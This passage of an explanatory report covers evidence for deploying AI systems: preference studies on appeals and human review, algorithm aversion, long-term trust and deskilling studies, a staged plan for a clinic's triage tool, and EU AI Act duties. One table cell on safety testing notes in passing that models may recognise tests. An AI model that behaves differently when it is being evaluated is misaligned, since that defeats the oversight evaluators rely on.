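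An average effect can be the opposite of what most people prefer. Suppose having a human decide raises the probability of choosing a system by 0.5 for 40% of applicants and lowers it by 0.1 for the other 60%. The average effect is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = +0.14, although most applicants prefer the machine. That probably did not happen here, since 77% of participants chose systems with a human more often than systems without one. However, eight choices per person give only a rough idea of individual preferences.

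The comparison between features also depends on the range of error rates, which ran from 10% to 30% in the experiment. If an employer cut wrongful rejections from 3% to 1%, the linear model would predict an increase of only about 0.03. Human involvement would then appear far more important than accuracy, just because accuracy had less room to improve.

### Why applicants value an appeal

Applicants might want an appeal only because it can reverse mistakes. If so, they should value it more when a system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejects 10%.

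Wang and colleagues found no such increase. The effect of an appeal changed by 0.001 between the lowest and highest error rates (90% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.022). They had decided in advance to treat a change of less than 0.05 as negligible, so the result is evidence that the effect hardly changed, not just a failure to detect a change. By the same standard, changes in the effects of the opt-out, the audit and explanations were also negligible.

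The effect of human involvement did not grow steadily with the error rate, as it should have if people wanted a human mainly to catch mistakes. It was 0.285 when the error rate was 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. But the fall was not significant in a different statistical model, so these results do not show that people want humans less when a system makes more errors.

People may value an appeal about equally across error rates because they see it as a sign of respect, whatever it corrects. The experiment cannot confirm this, because two other beliefs could have offset the greater need for correction at higher error rates. Participants may have doubted that an error-prone employer would run a good appeal process, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate.

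An employer should not assume that a more accurate system removes the demand for an appeal. But the evidence only covers error rates down to 10%, which is still high. Applicants might care much less about an appeal if the system wrongly rejected 1 in 1,000.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Nussberger and colleagues found a stronger preference for accuracy when the stakes were high, but the jurors wanted explanations in criminal justice, where the stakes are also high. These results may not conflict, because the slider studies covered vaccines, hurricane aid, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights, but not criminal justice.

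The ICO suggests that the value of an explanation depends on how urgent the decision is, whether the person can change the factors behind it, and how much room there is for bias or interpretation. For example, a stroke patient needs treatment immediately and can hardly dispute a scan, but an offender may know that the police have confused two people with the same name.

The setting also affects whether people want a human involved. Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, asked 1,099 people in Germany to rate AI systems for detecting tax fraud. Unlike in the hiring experiment, average approval was somewhat higher when the system worked without human supervision. The researchers suggest that people may see the machine as less biased than an official.

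The results also depend on how researchers pose the question. People have little reason to rate explanations low if they don't have to give anything up for them. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey in which 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but it did not ask what they would give up for it. Doctors may also want explanations because they have to justify decisions to patients, a reason patients might not share. The juries did include a trade-off, but they also offered a compromise, which most jurors chose for recruitment. Those jurors might have favoured either extreme if there had been no compromise.

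Even "accuracy" can mean different things. The jurors considered how well a system would pick candidates and concluded that several of them might be equally suitable. The job seekers read that a system would wrongly reject up to 30% of qualified applicants, possibly including themselves.

The job seekers were also choosing how an employer would judge them, while the jurors were advising an organisation on what to use. Some jurors noted that omitting explanations would save money, which probably matters less to a person waiting for a reply. None of these studies randomly assigned people to imagine either being judged or observing someone else being judged, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from their role.

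### What stated choices leave out

Participants in all these trade-off studies made hypothetical choices and could treat the stated accuracy as fact. A buyer seldom knows a system's accuracy in advance, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis model. Suppose a stroke system scores 95% on a benchmark but is right for only 85% of a hospital's own patients. It is then no more accurate than the partly explained system the jurors turned down, so they would no longer have their reason for preferring it, and the hospital could not cite their vote to justify using it. ICO concedes that the juries may have overemphasised accuracy and left out information about how robust the systems were.

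The features of the hiring systems were also idealised. As far as participants knew, an appeal was free, took no time and might always succeed. A real employer could advertise an appeal that takes two months and almost never changes the outcome. The experiment shows that applicants like the idea of an appeal, but it doesn't show that they would be satisfied with one that slow and unlikely to succeed.

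Participants also had to choose one of the systems offered. A hospital could not fairly report that 92% of jurors approved of unexplained AI for matching kidneys, because some of them might have preferred that doctors do the matching. A hiring system that wins most comparisons may only be the least bad of those offered.

Willingness to use a system is also different from believing it is legitimate. On five-point scales, participants in the hiring experiment averaged 3.24 for intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring, but only 2.85 for the legitimacy of the practice. About 150 of the 1,919 doubted that employers had the right to decide this way but still intended to apply. An employer that received as many applications as before could easily overlook their objections.

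Average preferences can also match the views of very few people. In the German study, most of the principles that Kieslich and colleagues tested appeared about equally important on average, with accountability slightly ahead. But the participants fell into five groups. The largest, at 31%, wanted a system to meet all the principles, while 24% cared little about any of them and 14% mainly wanted human control. The researchers excluded 104 people who gave every system the same rating, so the true share of indifferent people was probably higher. A tax office that designed its system around the average preferences could disappoint several of these groups.

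### Acceptance and justified use

Even an accurate measure of acceptance would not prove that a use is justified. A majority may accept a system because its errors fall on other people. If a city's residents voted on a tenant-screening model, for example, homeowners would not be harmed when it wrongly rejected an applicant. People can also accept a harmful system because they don't know about the harm or have come to expect nothing better.

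Human review, a popular safeguard, may also fail. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers deferred to the recommendations they were supposed to check, or made decisions less accurate when they intervened. An employer could respond to applicants' wishes by adding a reviewer who approves every rejection in a few seconds. Applicants would probably prefer that system to a machine deciding alone, even though it would treat them no better.

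Conversely, people may reject a system that would help them. If patients refused an accurate stroke tool because of a film about killer robots, the hospital would have good reason to correct the misunderstanding before dropping the tool. It would have less reason to dismiss patients who understood the tool but worried, as the jurors did, that no one could be held responsible for a fatal mistake.

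The public's judgement deserves most weight on questions of value, such as how many extra mistakes would be acceptable in exchange for the ability to challenge a decision. It is weaker evidence on questions of fact, such as whether an appeal would catch those mistakes. Members of the public can also provide information that test scores don't, as when a tenant says that the wait for an appeal is too long.

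A housing office could get more useful answers by consulting its own applicants, including people it has refused. It could include the current procedure as an option, give a realistic range for the new system's error rate, and state how long appeals take and how often they succeed. It should report separately the answers of those most likely to suffer from errors, because the largely unaffected majority would otherwise outweigh them. The applicants would still be judging a system they had not yet experienced, and their trust in it could change once they had.

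## Studies of trust over months and years

A single test session measures how much people trust a system they hardly know, and that trust may change over time. A tenant who approves of a housing system in a survey may change her mind when it loses her application, or when a neighbour describes a four-month wait for an appeal. Another tenant may come to depend on the system after a year without problems. The supplier may also replace the model during that year. Most research on AI-assisted decisions still consists of single sessions, according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026).

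### Three measures that can diverge

Researchers can measure trust in a system by asking people how much they trust it, counting how often they follow its recommendations, or checking whether they follow the right ones and reject the wrong ones. These measures can move in different directions over time. Suppose the nurses in three hospital wards start out alike, and each ward reviews 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. The figures below are invented.

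| | Stated trust (1 to 5) | Followed | Right ones followed | Wrong ones followed | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wards at the start | 3.5 | 80 | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| Ward A after a year | 4.2 | 70 | 62 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 74 |
| Ward B after a year | 3.0 | 90 | 74 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 78 |
| Ward C after a year | 3.0 | 72 | 70 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 88 |

Ward A would look most successful in a staff survey, and Ward B would look most successful by the number of recommendations accepted, though its nurses may just be too busy to question them. Decisions have improved only in Ward C, because the nurses there have learned to spot the system's mistakes.

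Of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 reported higher stated trust, confidence or willingness to adopt a system, but only 11 observed a positive change in clinicians' behaviour. Some of the others may not have measured behaviour, so these counts do not show that trust rarely affects it. The review also counts higher acceptance rates, as well as appropriate reliance, as positive changes, and Ward B improved by the acceptance standard. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that evaluations of clinical AI need to go beyond trust, reliance and acceptance, because these measures often fail to capture when the AI is useful to clinicians.

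### Leaving an algorithm after it errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes the best-known experiments on losing trust in algorithms. In the first, 361 people used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. First, some participants saw a statistical model make 15 predictions and learned the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own predictions for ten more students.

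People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Their average confidence in it was 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen neither the model's results nor their own. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. The researchers call this reluctance to use a superior algorithm "algorithm aversion". They found the same effect when people predicted US states' ranks by number of airline passengers, although people's errors on this task were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

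*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that, in a similar task, people were much more willing to use a model if they had a little control over its predictions. Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. In another experiment, with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment made no detectable difference. The model was chosen by 71% of participants who could change its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 68% of those who could change them by up to 2, and 47% of those who could not change them at all.

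In these experiments, it was good that participants used the model more, because it performed better than they did. A supplier could win acceptance for a poor system the same way, by adding a slider that barely affects the output.

The researchers also tested whether the benefit lasts. They had 818 people make ten predictions, told them how they had done, and let them choose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model kept more confidence in it after it erred and were more willing to use it again. The paper calls the results of limited adjustment better "long-term performance", but "long-term" here means a second round in the same online survey. A nurse who uses a dosing assistant every day for a year has far more time to learn how often it errs and whether her adjustments help.

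### How general is algorithm aversion?

In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Telling people that an algorithm can learn made them less averse to it. Telling a hospital this would be helpful if its supplier corrects the model's errors, but misleading if the model stays the same.

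Two large meta-analyses also found that aversion to AI is not universal. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covered 163 studies with 82,078 people. It found that people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

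These averages show that people do not start out with a fixed dislike of AI. Participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model perform were also more confident in it than in human predictions. But the averages do not isolate the effect of errors, which still seem to matter. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, report that managers made larger corrections after poor forecasts labelled as AI than after equally poor ones from a traditional model.

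The decline in aversion over the years is also weak evidence about how any one person's trust develops. Researchers in 2015 and 2025 tested different people, usually with different systems and questions. Aversion could fall across these studies even if everyone who used a particular system trusted it less each month. To rule this out, researchers have to test the same people repeatedly.

### The same people over days and weeks

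In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an ordinary chatbot, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a survey they had filled in.

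In all three groups, ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 points per session, and participants reported being more willing to follow its advice. But they rated its responses no more appropriate on the fifth day than on the first, which suggests that familiarity alone can raise trust.

The study cannot confirm this explanation because every participant used a chatbot. Without a group that only answered the daily questions, the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from using the chatbot rather than from repeating the survey. They also tested overreliance only once, at the end, by counting how many impossible uses for a household object participants accepted from an AI. The three groups did not differ significantly, but a single test cannot show whether overreliance grew during the week.

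People's reports also differed from their behaviour, so a company that relied on questionnaires would have missed a difference between the chatbots. Participants whose chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations did not describe their conversations as more intimate than participants with the ordinary chatbot did. But the number of personal details in their messages rose by about 0.25 per session, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary chatbot.

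Five days may also be too short to distinguish lasting trust from novelty. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a four-week study that recruited 139 users of AI companions. The study ran that long because earlier research suggested that non-linear changes take at least four weeks to appear. If enthusiasm grows for ten days and then fades, a five-day study would record only the growth.

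*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) and *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) each followed its participants over time, but they measured different things. The second surveyed participants in three waves. They came to see AI as more reliable, while some of their other ratings fell towards the middle of the scale, and the paper interprets this as "calibrated trust". But whether their trust was calibrated depends on how reliable the AI actually was for them, which opinion ratings do not measure. The models may have improved between waves, and participants' trust could have grown faster or more slowly than the models' reliability.

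Some evidence suggests that experience can make people trust AI too much. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Zhang found that people were especially likely to rely too much on AI when decisions were difficult and after repeated interactions.

Researchers usually have less control over conditions in longer studies. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that trials typically last weeks, while field studies can follow people for longer but cannot establish causes. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) is a field study of logistics experts, some of whom had worked with an AI planning system since its introduction several years earlier. They had come to trust it even though they could clearly describe its flaws.

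The experts sometimes rejected correct plans to protect their colleagues' well-being. A measure of appropriate reliance would count each of these decisions as a mistake. But the most efficient plan can still give a driver an exhausting week, so the experts may have been right to reject it. Researchers need to ask why people override a system before they treat every override as misplaced distrust.

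Interviews are a good way to discover such reasons, but people do not reliably remember how their trust developed over several years. Few studies have measured all three kinds of trust in the same professionals over months, using cases where the right answer is known.

### Skills after the AI is gone

Someone can rely on a system sensibly while gradually losing the ability to work without it. De Jong points out that none of the three measures would detect this loss. The loss matters when the system fails, and also while it is working, because people need some skill of their own to notice its mistakes.

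Mondal and Bhardwaj define the usefulness of an AI system as a change in what a person is capable of:

*U* = *C*(after) − *C*(before).

The baseline can be either what a person could do before ever using the system or what they can do now without it. Testing the person later without the system and comparing the result with the first baseline shows whether their skills have lasted. Comparing their performance using the system with the second baseline shows how much it helps them now.

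In three sessions over four weeks, participants in the misinformation study judged whether news items were real, discussed the same items with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot reduced their belief in false items, but the 67 people who completed the study did not develop a lasting ability to spot them unaided. A test of assisted performance alone would have wrongly suggested that the chatbot taught them this skill.

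Evidence about professionals comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 Polish study of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterward.

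Sánchez considers this result a reason to investigate further, not proof that AI caused a loss of skill. The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI. Detection could also have fallen because later patients had fewer adenomas or doctors were busier.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

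| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was practically the same as at the start. Their odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), and the experienced doctors' odds were 0.93 times the original (0.76 to 1.12).

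These intervals are consistent with a moderate loss of skill. The lower limit for experienced doctors corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The result for inexperienced doctors also depends largely on four people, who performed 420 of the group's 476 colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The other three performed 14, 17 and 25.

All the doctors went through the three phases in the same order, and there was no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came an average of about 17 months after their first. Trainees might have improved in that time without AI, so an unchanged detection rate could mean that using AI kept them from gaining skills. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time, but because the phases followed one another, the effects of time and phase are hard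 to separate.

AI might help trainees learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked training with AI to better colonoscopies later. The study included only six doctors, so one or two unusually able trainees could have produced the difference.

Some loss of skill could be acceptable if the AI helps enough. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Suppose a hospital gained those 14.4 percentage points whenever the AI was running and lost the Polish study's 6 points whenever it was not. If the AI was unavailable for a share *f* of colonoscopies, the gains and losses would balance at

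14.4(1 − *f*) = 6*f*,

which gives *f* ≈ 71%. The hospital would still find more adenomas overall unless the AI was off most of the time. This calculation combines results from different hospitals and is only illustrative. It also does not apply to doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing detectable from the AI. For them, any loss of skill would be a pure cost.

### When the system changes

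A measurement of trust applies to the version that people used. The logistics experts reported that frequent efforts to improve their planning system disrupted their trust because the changes made the system harder to understand and control. This suggests that improvements can disrupt trust, but the evidence comes from interviews about one system. There is even less direct evidence of how chatbot updates affect trust over time.

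An update can do harm even if it makes the system more accurate. Suppose a dosing assistant gets 50 of 1,000 doses wrong, all for infants. The nurses have learned this, so they check every infant's dose and catch 45 of the errors. The supplier then releases a version that gets only 30 doses wrong, all for patients with kidney disease. The nurses don't know to check these patients' doses, so they miss all 30 errors. The benchmark score would rise from 95% to 97%, but the number of patients who received a wrong dose would rise from 5 to 30.

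The nurses' trust in the old version was well founded because they knew when not to rely on it. The supplier could preserve much of that benefit by telling them which kinds of cases the new version handles differently, which they could not learn from a higher overall score. Users of chat products may not even know that the version has changed.

If every nurse gets an update on the same day, researchers cannot easily separate its effect from the passage of time. They can if the hospital updates some randomly chosen wards first. Suppose nurses in those wards go from accepting 20% of wrong recommendations to accepting 35%, while nurses with the old version go from 20% to 28%. The estimated effect of the update is

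(35 − 20) − (28 − 20) = 7 percentage points.

The other 8 points would have occurred without the update, perhaps because the nurses were growing less careful. Anyone comparing only the figures from before and after the update would have attributed all 15 points to it.

### A sound design for a long study

The clinic that sorts patients' messages by urgency could build such a study into its introduction of the system.

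| Element | What the clinic would do | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Have nurses sort sample messages before the system arrives | Mistaking an old weakness for a lost skill |
| Repeated measures | Every three months, ask the same nurses about their trust and test them with and without the system | Mistaking early enthusiasm for lasting trust |
| Comparison group | Choose at random which teams start six months later | Crediting or blaming the system for changes that would have happened anyway |
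| Known errors | Include sample messages that the system sorts wrongly, according to a panel of doctors | Counting blind acceptance as success |
| Record of updates | Store the version number with every recommendation | Applying one version's results to another |

The clinic should also record who drops out. Suppose 100 nurses rate their trust at 3.0 on average, and the 30 most sceptical, who all rated it 2, later leave the study. The average among the remaining 70 is 3.4, although nobody has changed their mind. Akbulut and colleagues avoided this error by analysing the same 992 people throughout, but their results may not apply to the tenth of participants who left.

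A comparison group becomes harder to maintain as a tool becomes popular. Some developers in METR's later research were unwilling to work without AI, and nurses may feel the same after a few months. Giving some teams the tool later avoids asking anyone to give it up, but the comparison ends once every team has it. After that, short tests without the tool can still reveal a loss of skill relative to the baseline.

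The clinic can detect smaller changes if it includes more known errors. To detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of errors that nurses accept, it needs about 290 responses to wrong recommendations in each round, by the sample-size formula used earlier for treatment failures. With 30 nurses, each would see about ten wrong recommendations per round. These need to be mixed with enough correct ones that the nurses don't start to expect a mistake every time.

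## Combining the evidence in one deployment decision

A clinic cannot afford a randomised trial, a citizens' jury and a two-year study for every product it is offered. It has to decide what to measure, in what order, and which results would lead it to reject a product. The table pairs each quality with the method that gives the most direct evidence about it, and gives rough costs.

| Quality | Best available method | What a benchmark adds | Cost | Main weakness |
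|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test on a sample of the organisation's own cases | A shortlist | Days or weeks | Leaves out what people do with the output |
| Benefit to users | Randomised trial with and without the system | A reason to skip trials of very weak systems | Weeks or months, and thousands of patients if the outcome is rare | The version may be obsolete when the results arrive |
| Explainability | Experiment with planted errors that people try to catch or contest | Automatic fidelity scores that expose misleading explanations | Weeks | People may check more carefully in a test than at work |
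| Safety | Attempts to provoke failures, then limited release and monitoring | Cheap detection of common failures | Continues as long as the system is in use | Rare failures may stay hidden, and models may recognise tests |
| Acceptability | Choice experiments and deliberation with the people affected | Error rates to tell participants, if they hold locally | Weeks, and £18,000 in jurors' fees for the two British juries | People judge a system they have not yet used |
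| Lasting trust | Repeated tests of the same people, with and without the system | A warning that a new version behaves differently | Months or years | People drop out and suppliers change the system |

When two of these methods give conflicting results, the conflict can help locate the problem. If a system sorts the clinic's messages well but nurses do no better with it, the cause may be how it presents its advice or how nurses respond, and a more accurate model may not help. If a trial goes well but monitoring finds failures a year later, the clinic should check whether its patients, staff or software version have changed. If patients benefit but object to the terms, adding a phone line to a nurse may be cheaper than buying another product.

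### A framework based on what people can do

Mondal and Bhardwaj, who collected the 28 cases of disappointing systems, propose a framework for planning such evaluations called Stakeholder-Centered Utility Evaluation (SCU-GenEval). It uses their measure of usefulness, which is a person's capability after using a system minus their capability before, and calculates it separately for each combination of person, goal and setting. Capability is a list of measurements, such as the quality of the person's decisions and how well they work unaided, so the result is a list of changes.

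Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate it with an invented company that is deciding whether to give its 5,000 engineers a coding assistant called DevAssist. The supplier reports a score of 89% on a coding benchmark and says engineers complete tickets (units of assigned work) 32% faster. A conventional evaluation would stop there and recommend the product. SCU-GenEval has four stages:

1. **Identify the people affected and their goals.** For DevAssist, these are senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the people who use the company's software.
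2. **Decide which abilities matter and how to measure them.** The list for DevAssist includes working speed, learning, security and users' trust. The 89% score measures none of these directly.
3. **Predict how the system could change those abilities.** Junior engineers who accept suggestions without working through the problem might learn less, for example.
4. **Measure the changes.** The company compares people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, repeats the tests over time, and checks its records for the predicted causes.

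In the example, the scores are +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers and −0.5 for security review. Each score is a weighted sum of several measurements. Mondal and Bhardwaj allow such sums for ranking options but warn that "aggregation is itself a form of concealment".

A calculation with invented staff numbers shows why. If the company has 3,200 senior, 1,500 junior and 300 security engineers, the average score is

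(3,200 × 0.4 − 1,500 × 0.3 − 300 × 0.5) / 5,000 = +0.136.

If a company instead has 2,000 senior and 2,700 junior engineers, the average is −0.032. The product affects each kind of engineer the same way in both companies, but based on the average, one company would buy it and the other would reject it. Both might do better to offer it only to senior engineers, if the senior engineers' code is not what creates the extra problems for security.

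Security measurements alone could also reverse the decision. Pearce and co-authors, whom Mondal and Bhardwaj cite, found known types of vulnerability in about 40% of the code completions they tested from GitHub's Copilot. Suppose an average ticket takes 10 hours and DevAssist saves 3.2 of them. If DevAssist adds a flaw to one ticket in ten and each flaw takes 40 hours to fix, repairs take an average of 4 hours per ticket, more than the company saves.

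One objection to the framework is that evaluators have to choose whose goals count and how to measure them, which makes the results subjective. Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that benchmark designers make the same choices without stating them. Their proposal is that organisations register their choices before deployment, so that nobody can switch to a more flattering measure afterwards. Registration makes the choices easier to inspect, but a company could still leave its security engineers off the list of people whose goals count.

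Mondal and Bhardwaj apply the proposed SCU-GenEval framework to DevAssist and use it to list questions about Epic's sepsis model, but neither exercise tests whether the framework leads to better decisions. No one appears to have published a trial that does. Researchers could run one by having some organisations plan their evaluations with the framework and others in their usual way, then comparing how the chosen systems perform a year later.

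### A staged decision

The clinic that sorts messages by urgency can save money by running cheap tests first and dropping products that fail them. Suppose it receives 1,000 messages a week, including about 50 emergencies. In the invented plan below, the clinic writes down the conditions before seeing any results.

| Stage | What the clinic does | Condition for continuing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
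| Benchmarks | Compares ten products on medical knowledge and on the languages its patients use | The product is not far behind the others | 1 day |
| Local test | Runs the remaining products on past messages, including 300 emergencies | At least 95% of emergencies and 85% of second-language writers' messages sorted correctly | 2 weeks |
| Trial with users | Randomly assigns nurses to handle past messages with or without the product | Nurses with the product find more emergencies within an hour | 2 weeks |
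| Consultation | Asks patients about the product, its error rates and the current procedure | Those most exposed to errors accept the terms, or the clinic changes them | 3 weeks, alongside the tests |
| Limited release | Uses the product for a random half of new messages | Fewer than nine missed emergencies among the first 200 | About 8 weeks |
| Monitoring | Rereads a random sample of messages marked routine | No breach of the agreed limits | As long as the product is in use |

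The local test needs many emergencies because a small sample cannot confirm that a product meets the clinic's 95% minimum. System C, the only one of the three earlier systems to satisfy the clinic, caught 48 of 50 emergencies. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from 86% to over 99%, so the true rate could be well below the minimum. If System C caught 294 of 300, the lower limit would be 95.7%, and the clinic could be reasonably confident that the system meets the minimum.

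A local test can also cover requirements that general benchmarks omit. Danny Major, who has worked with insurers and healthcare providers, writes that insurers increasingly check whether an answer is correct, compliant and safe for a particular customer. A fluent answer that misstates what a policy covers would fail that check. This is one practitioner's account, so it does not establish how common these checks are.

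Running the user trial on past messages avoids exposing patients to an untested system. If nurses find 80% of emergencies within an hour without the product and 88% with it, the sample-size formula used earlier gives about 325 emergencies per group. With fifteen nurses in each group, each nurse would handle about 22 emergencies, mixed with several hundred routine messages. This trial shows whether nurses sort messages better with the product, but not whether patients recover more often.

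The clinic should begin consulting patients before the local test, because they have a stake in where it sets its minimums. Once the tests are complete, the clinic can show patients realistic error rates. Patients who write in a second language might then ask for a way to mark a message as urgent themselves.

During the limited release, the product changes only the order in which nurses read messages. They still read every message the same day, so they find every emergency the product misses, usually within hours. Nurses handle the other half of the messages in the usual order, as a comparison group.

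The limit of nine missed emergencies balances the risk of stopping a good product against the risk of keeping a poor one. If emergencies are independent, a product that catches 98% of them has a 2% chance of reaching the limit in 200 emergencies. That chance rises to about two thirds for a product that catches 95%, and to 99.9% for one that catches 90%. The clinic can stop at the ninth miss instead of waiting for the 200th emergency without changing these probabilities, because the count of misses never goes down.

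The clinic should set the rule in advance because staff who have spent months on a product may be tempted to explain away each failure. The rule should also list events that stop the release immediately, such as serious harm to a patient whose message the product marked as routine. If the supplier changes the model, the clinic should repeat the local test before using the new version.

### Minimum standards and trade-offs

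Under the clinic's plan, a product cannot make up for missed emergencies by sorting routine messages well. An alternative is to give each result *Uₖ* a weight *wₖ* and approve the product if the total, Σ*wₖUₖ*, is high enough. A large enough gain on one quality can then offset any loss on another.

Overall accuracy already involves a trade-off of this kind because it gives every message the same weight, so a missed heart attack counts as much as a misplaced request for a repeat prescription. The clinic could give emergencies more weight, but someone would still have to decide how many misplaced prescription requests should count as much as one missed heart attack.

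The case for minimums is strongest when some people gain and others lose. Faster replies to fluent writers do not compensate a second-language writer whose emergency message goes unread. A minimum also protects small groups, whose results barely affect a total.

However, minimum standards can keep out systems that would do more good than harm. If nurses catch 90% of emergencies without AI and 94% with a particular product, that product would help patients even though it fails a 95% standard. The clinic should therefore compare outcomes with and without the product, unless the law sets an absolute limit.

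Having many minimums also makes the clinic more likely to reject a good product by chance. Suppose a good product has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent tests. Its chance of passing all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the clinic would reject about a quarter of such products. Larger samples reduce this problem but take longer to test.

A sensible compromise is to set a few minimums for serious harms and allow trade-offs above them. The clinic rejects any product with *Uₖ* < *mₖ* for any quality that has a minimum *mₖ*, then chooses the remaining product with the highest Σ*wₖUₖ*. The minimums should differ between uses. A strict explainability standard for stroke diagnosis would have conflicted with the choices of the British jurors, who mostly chose accuracy, but it would suit many of their choices in criminal justice.

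Article 9 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, similarly requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall risk to be acceptable. A supplier therefore cannot use a low average risk to justify an unacceptable risk from one hazard. The article also calls for "an appropriate balance" in how suppliers carry out protective measures, which leaves some room for trade-offs.

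### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's strictest rules for deployed systems apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Annex III of the Act also includes emergency patient triage, so the clinic's system might count as high-risk if the clinic were in the EU.

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems need an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and suppliers must declare in the instructions that level and the measures they used. The article directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks but sets no minimum score. Article 9 requires suppliers to test a system before sale against measures and probability thresholds that are set beforehand and suit its purpose. Tests in real-world conditions are optional.

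After the sale, Article 72 requires suppliers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, according to a written plan. Under Article 26, organisations that use a system must keep its automatic logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. They must also suspend it if they have reason to believe that using it as instructed may present a risk covered by the Act. A stopping rule would help the clinic recognise when it must suspend the system.

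Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to Buijsman's proposal to require reasons for the final decision instead of an account of the model's calculations. Such an explanation may be enough to reveal that the decision used a wrong income figure, but a vague account of the system's role could leave out what influenced the result.

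None of these five articles requires a randomised trial of whether people benefit or a consultation on whether they find the use acceptable, so an organisation could comply with all five and still lack evidence on both questions.

Most of these duties have also been delayed. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for rules on high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for rules on AI in regulated products.

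Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 9, 15 and 26. Articles 72 and 86 are in a later chapter, but they depend on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which are also delayed, so they will probably have little effect before the same dates. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

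Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, which covers how suppliers manage quality. Until the others are published, suppliers have little official help in deciding what level of accuracy is appropriate.

### Guidance in the United States

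The US standards agency NIST published voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmarks in January 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks to suit the purpose of an evaluation, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The best-practice guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow it closely and still not know what decision a score supports.

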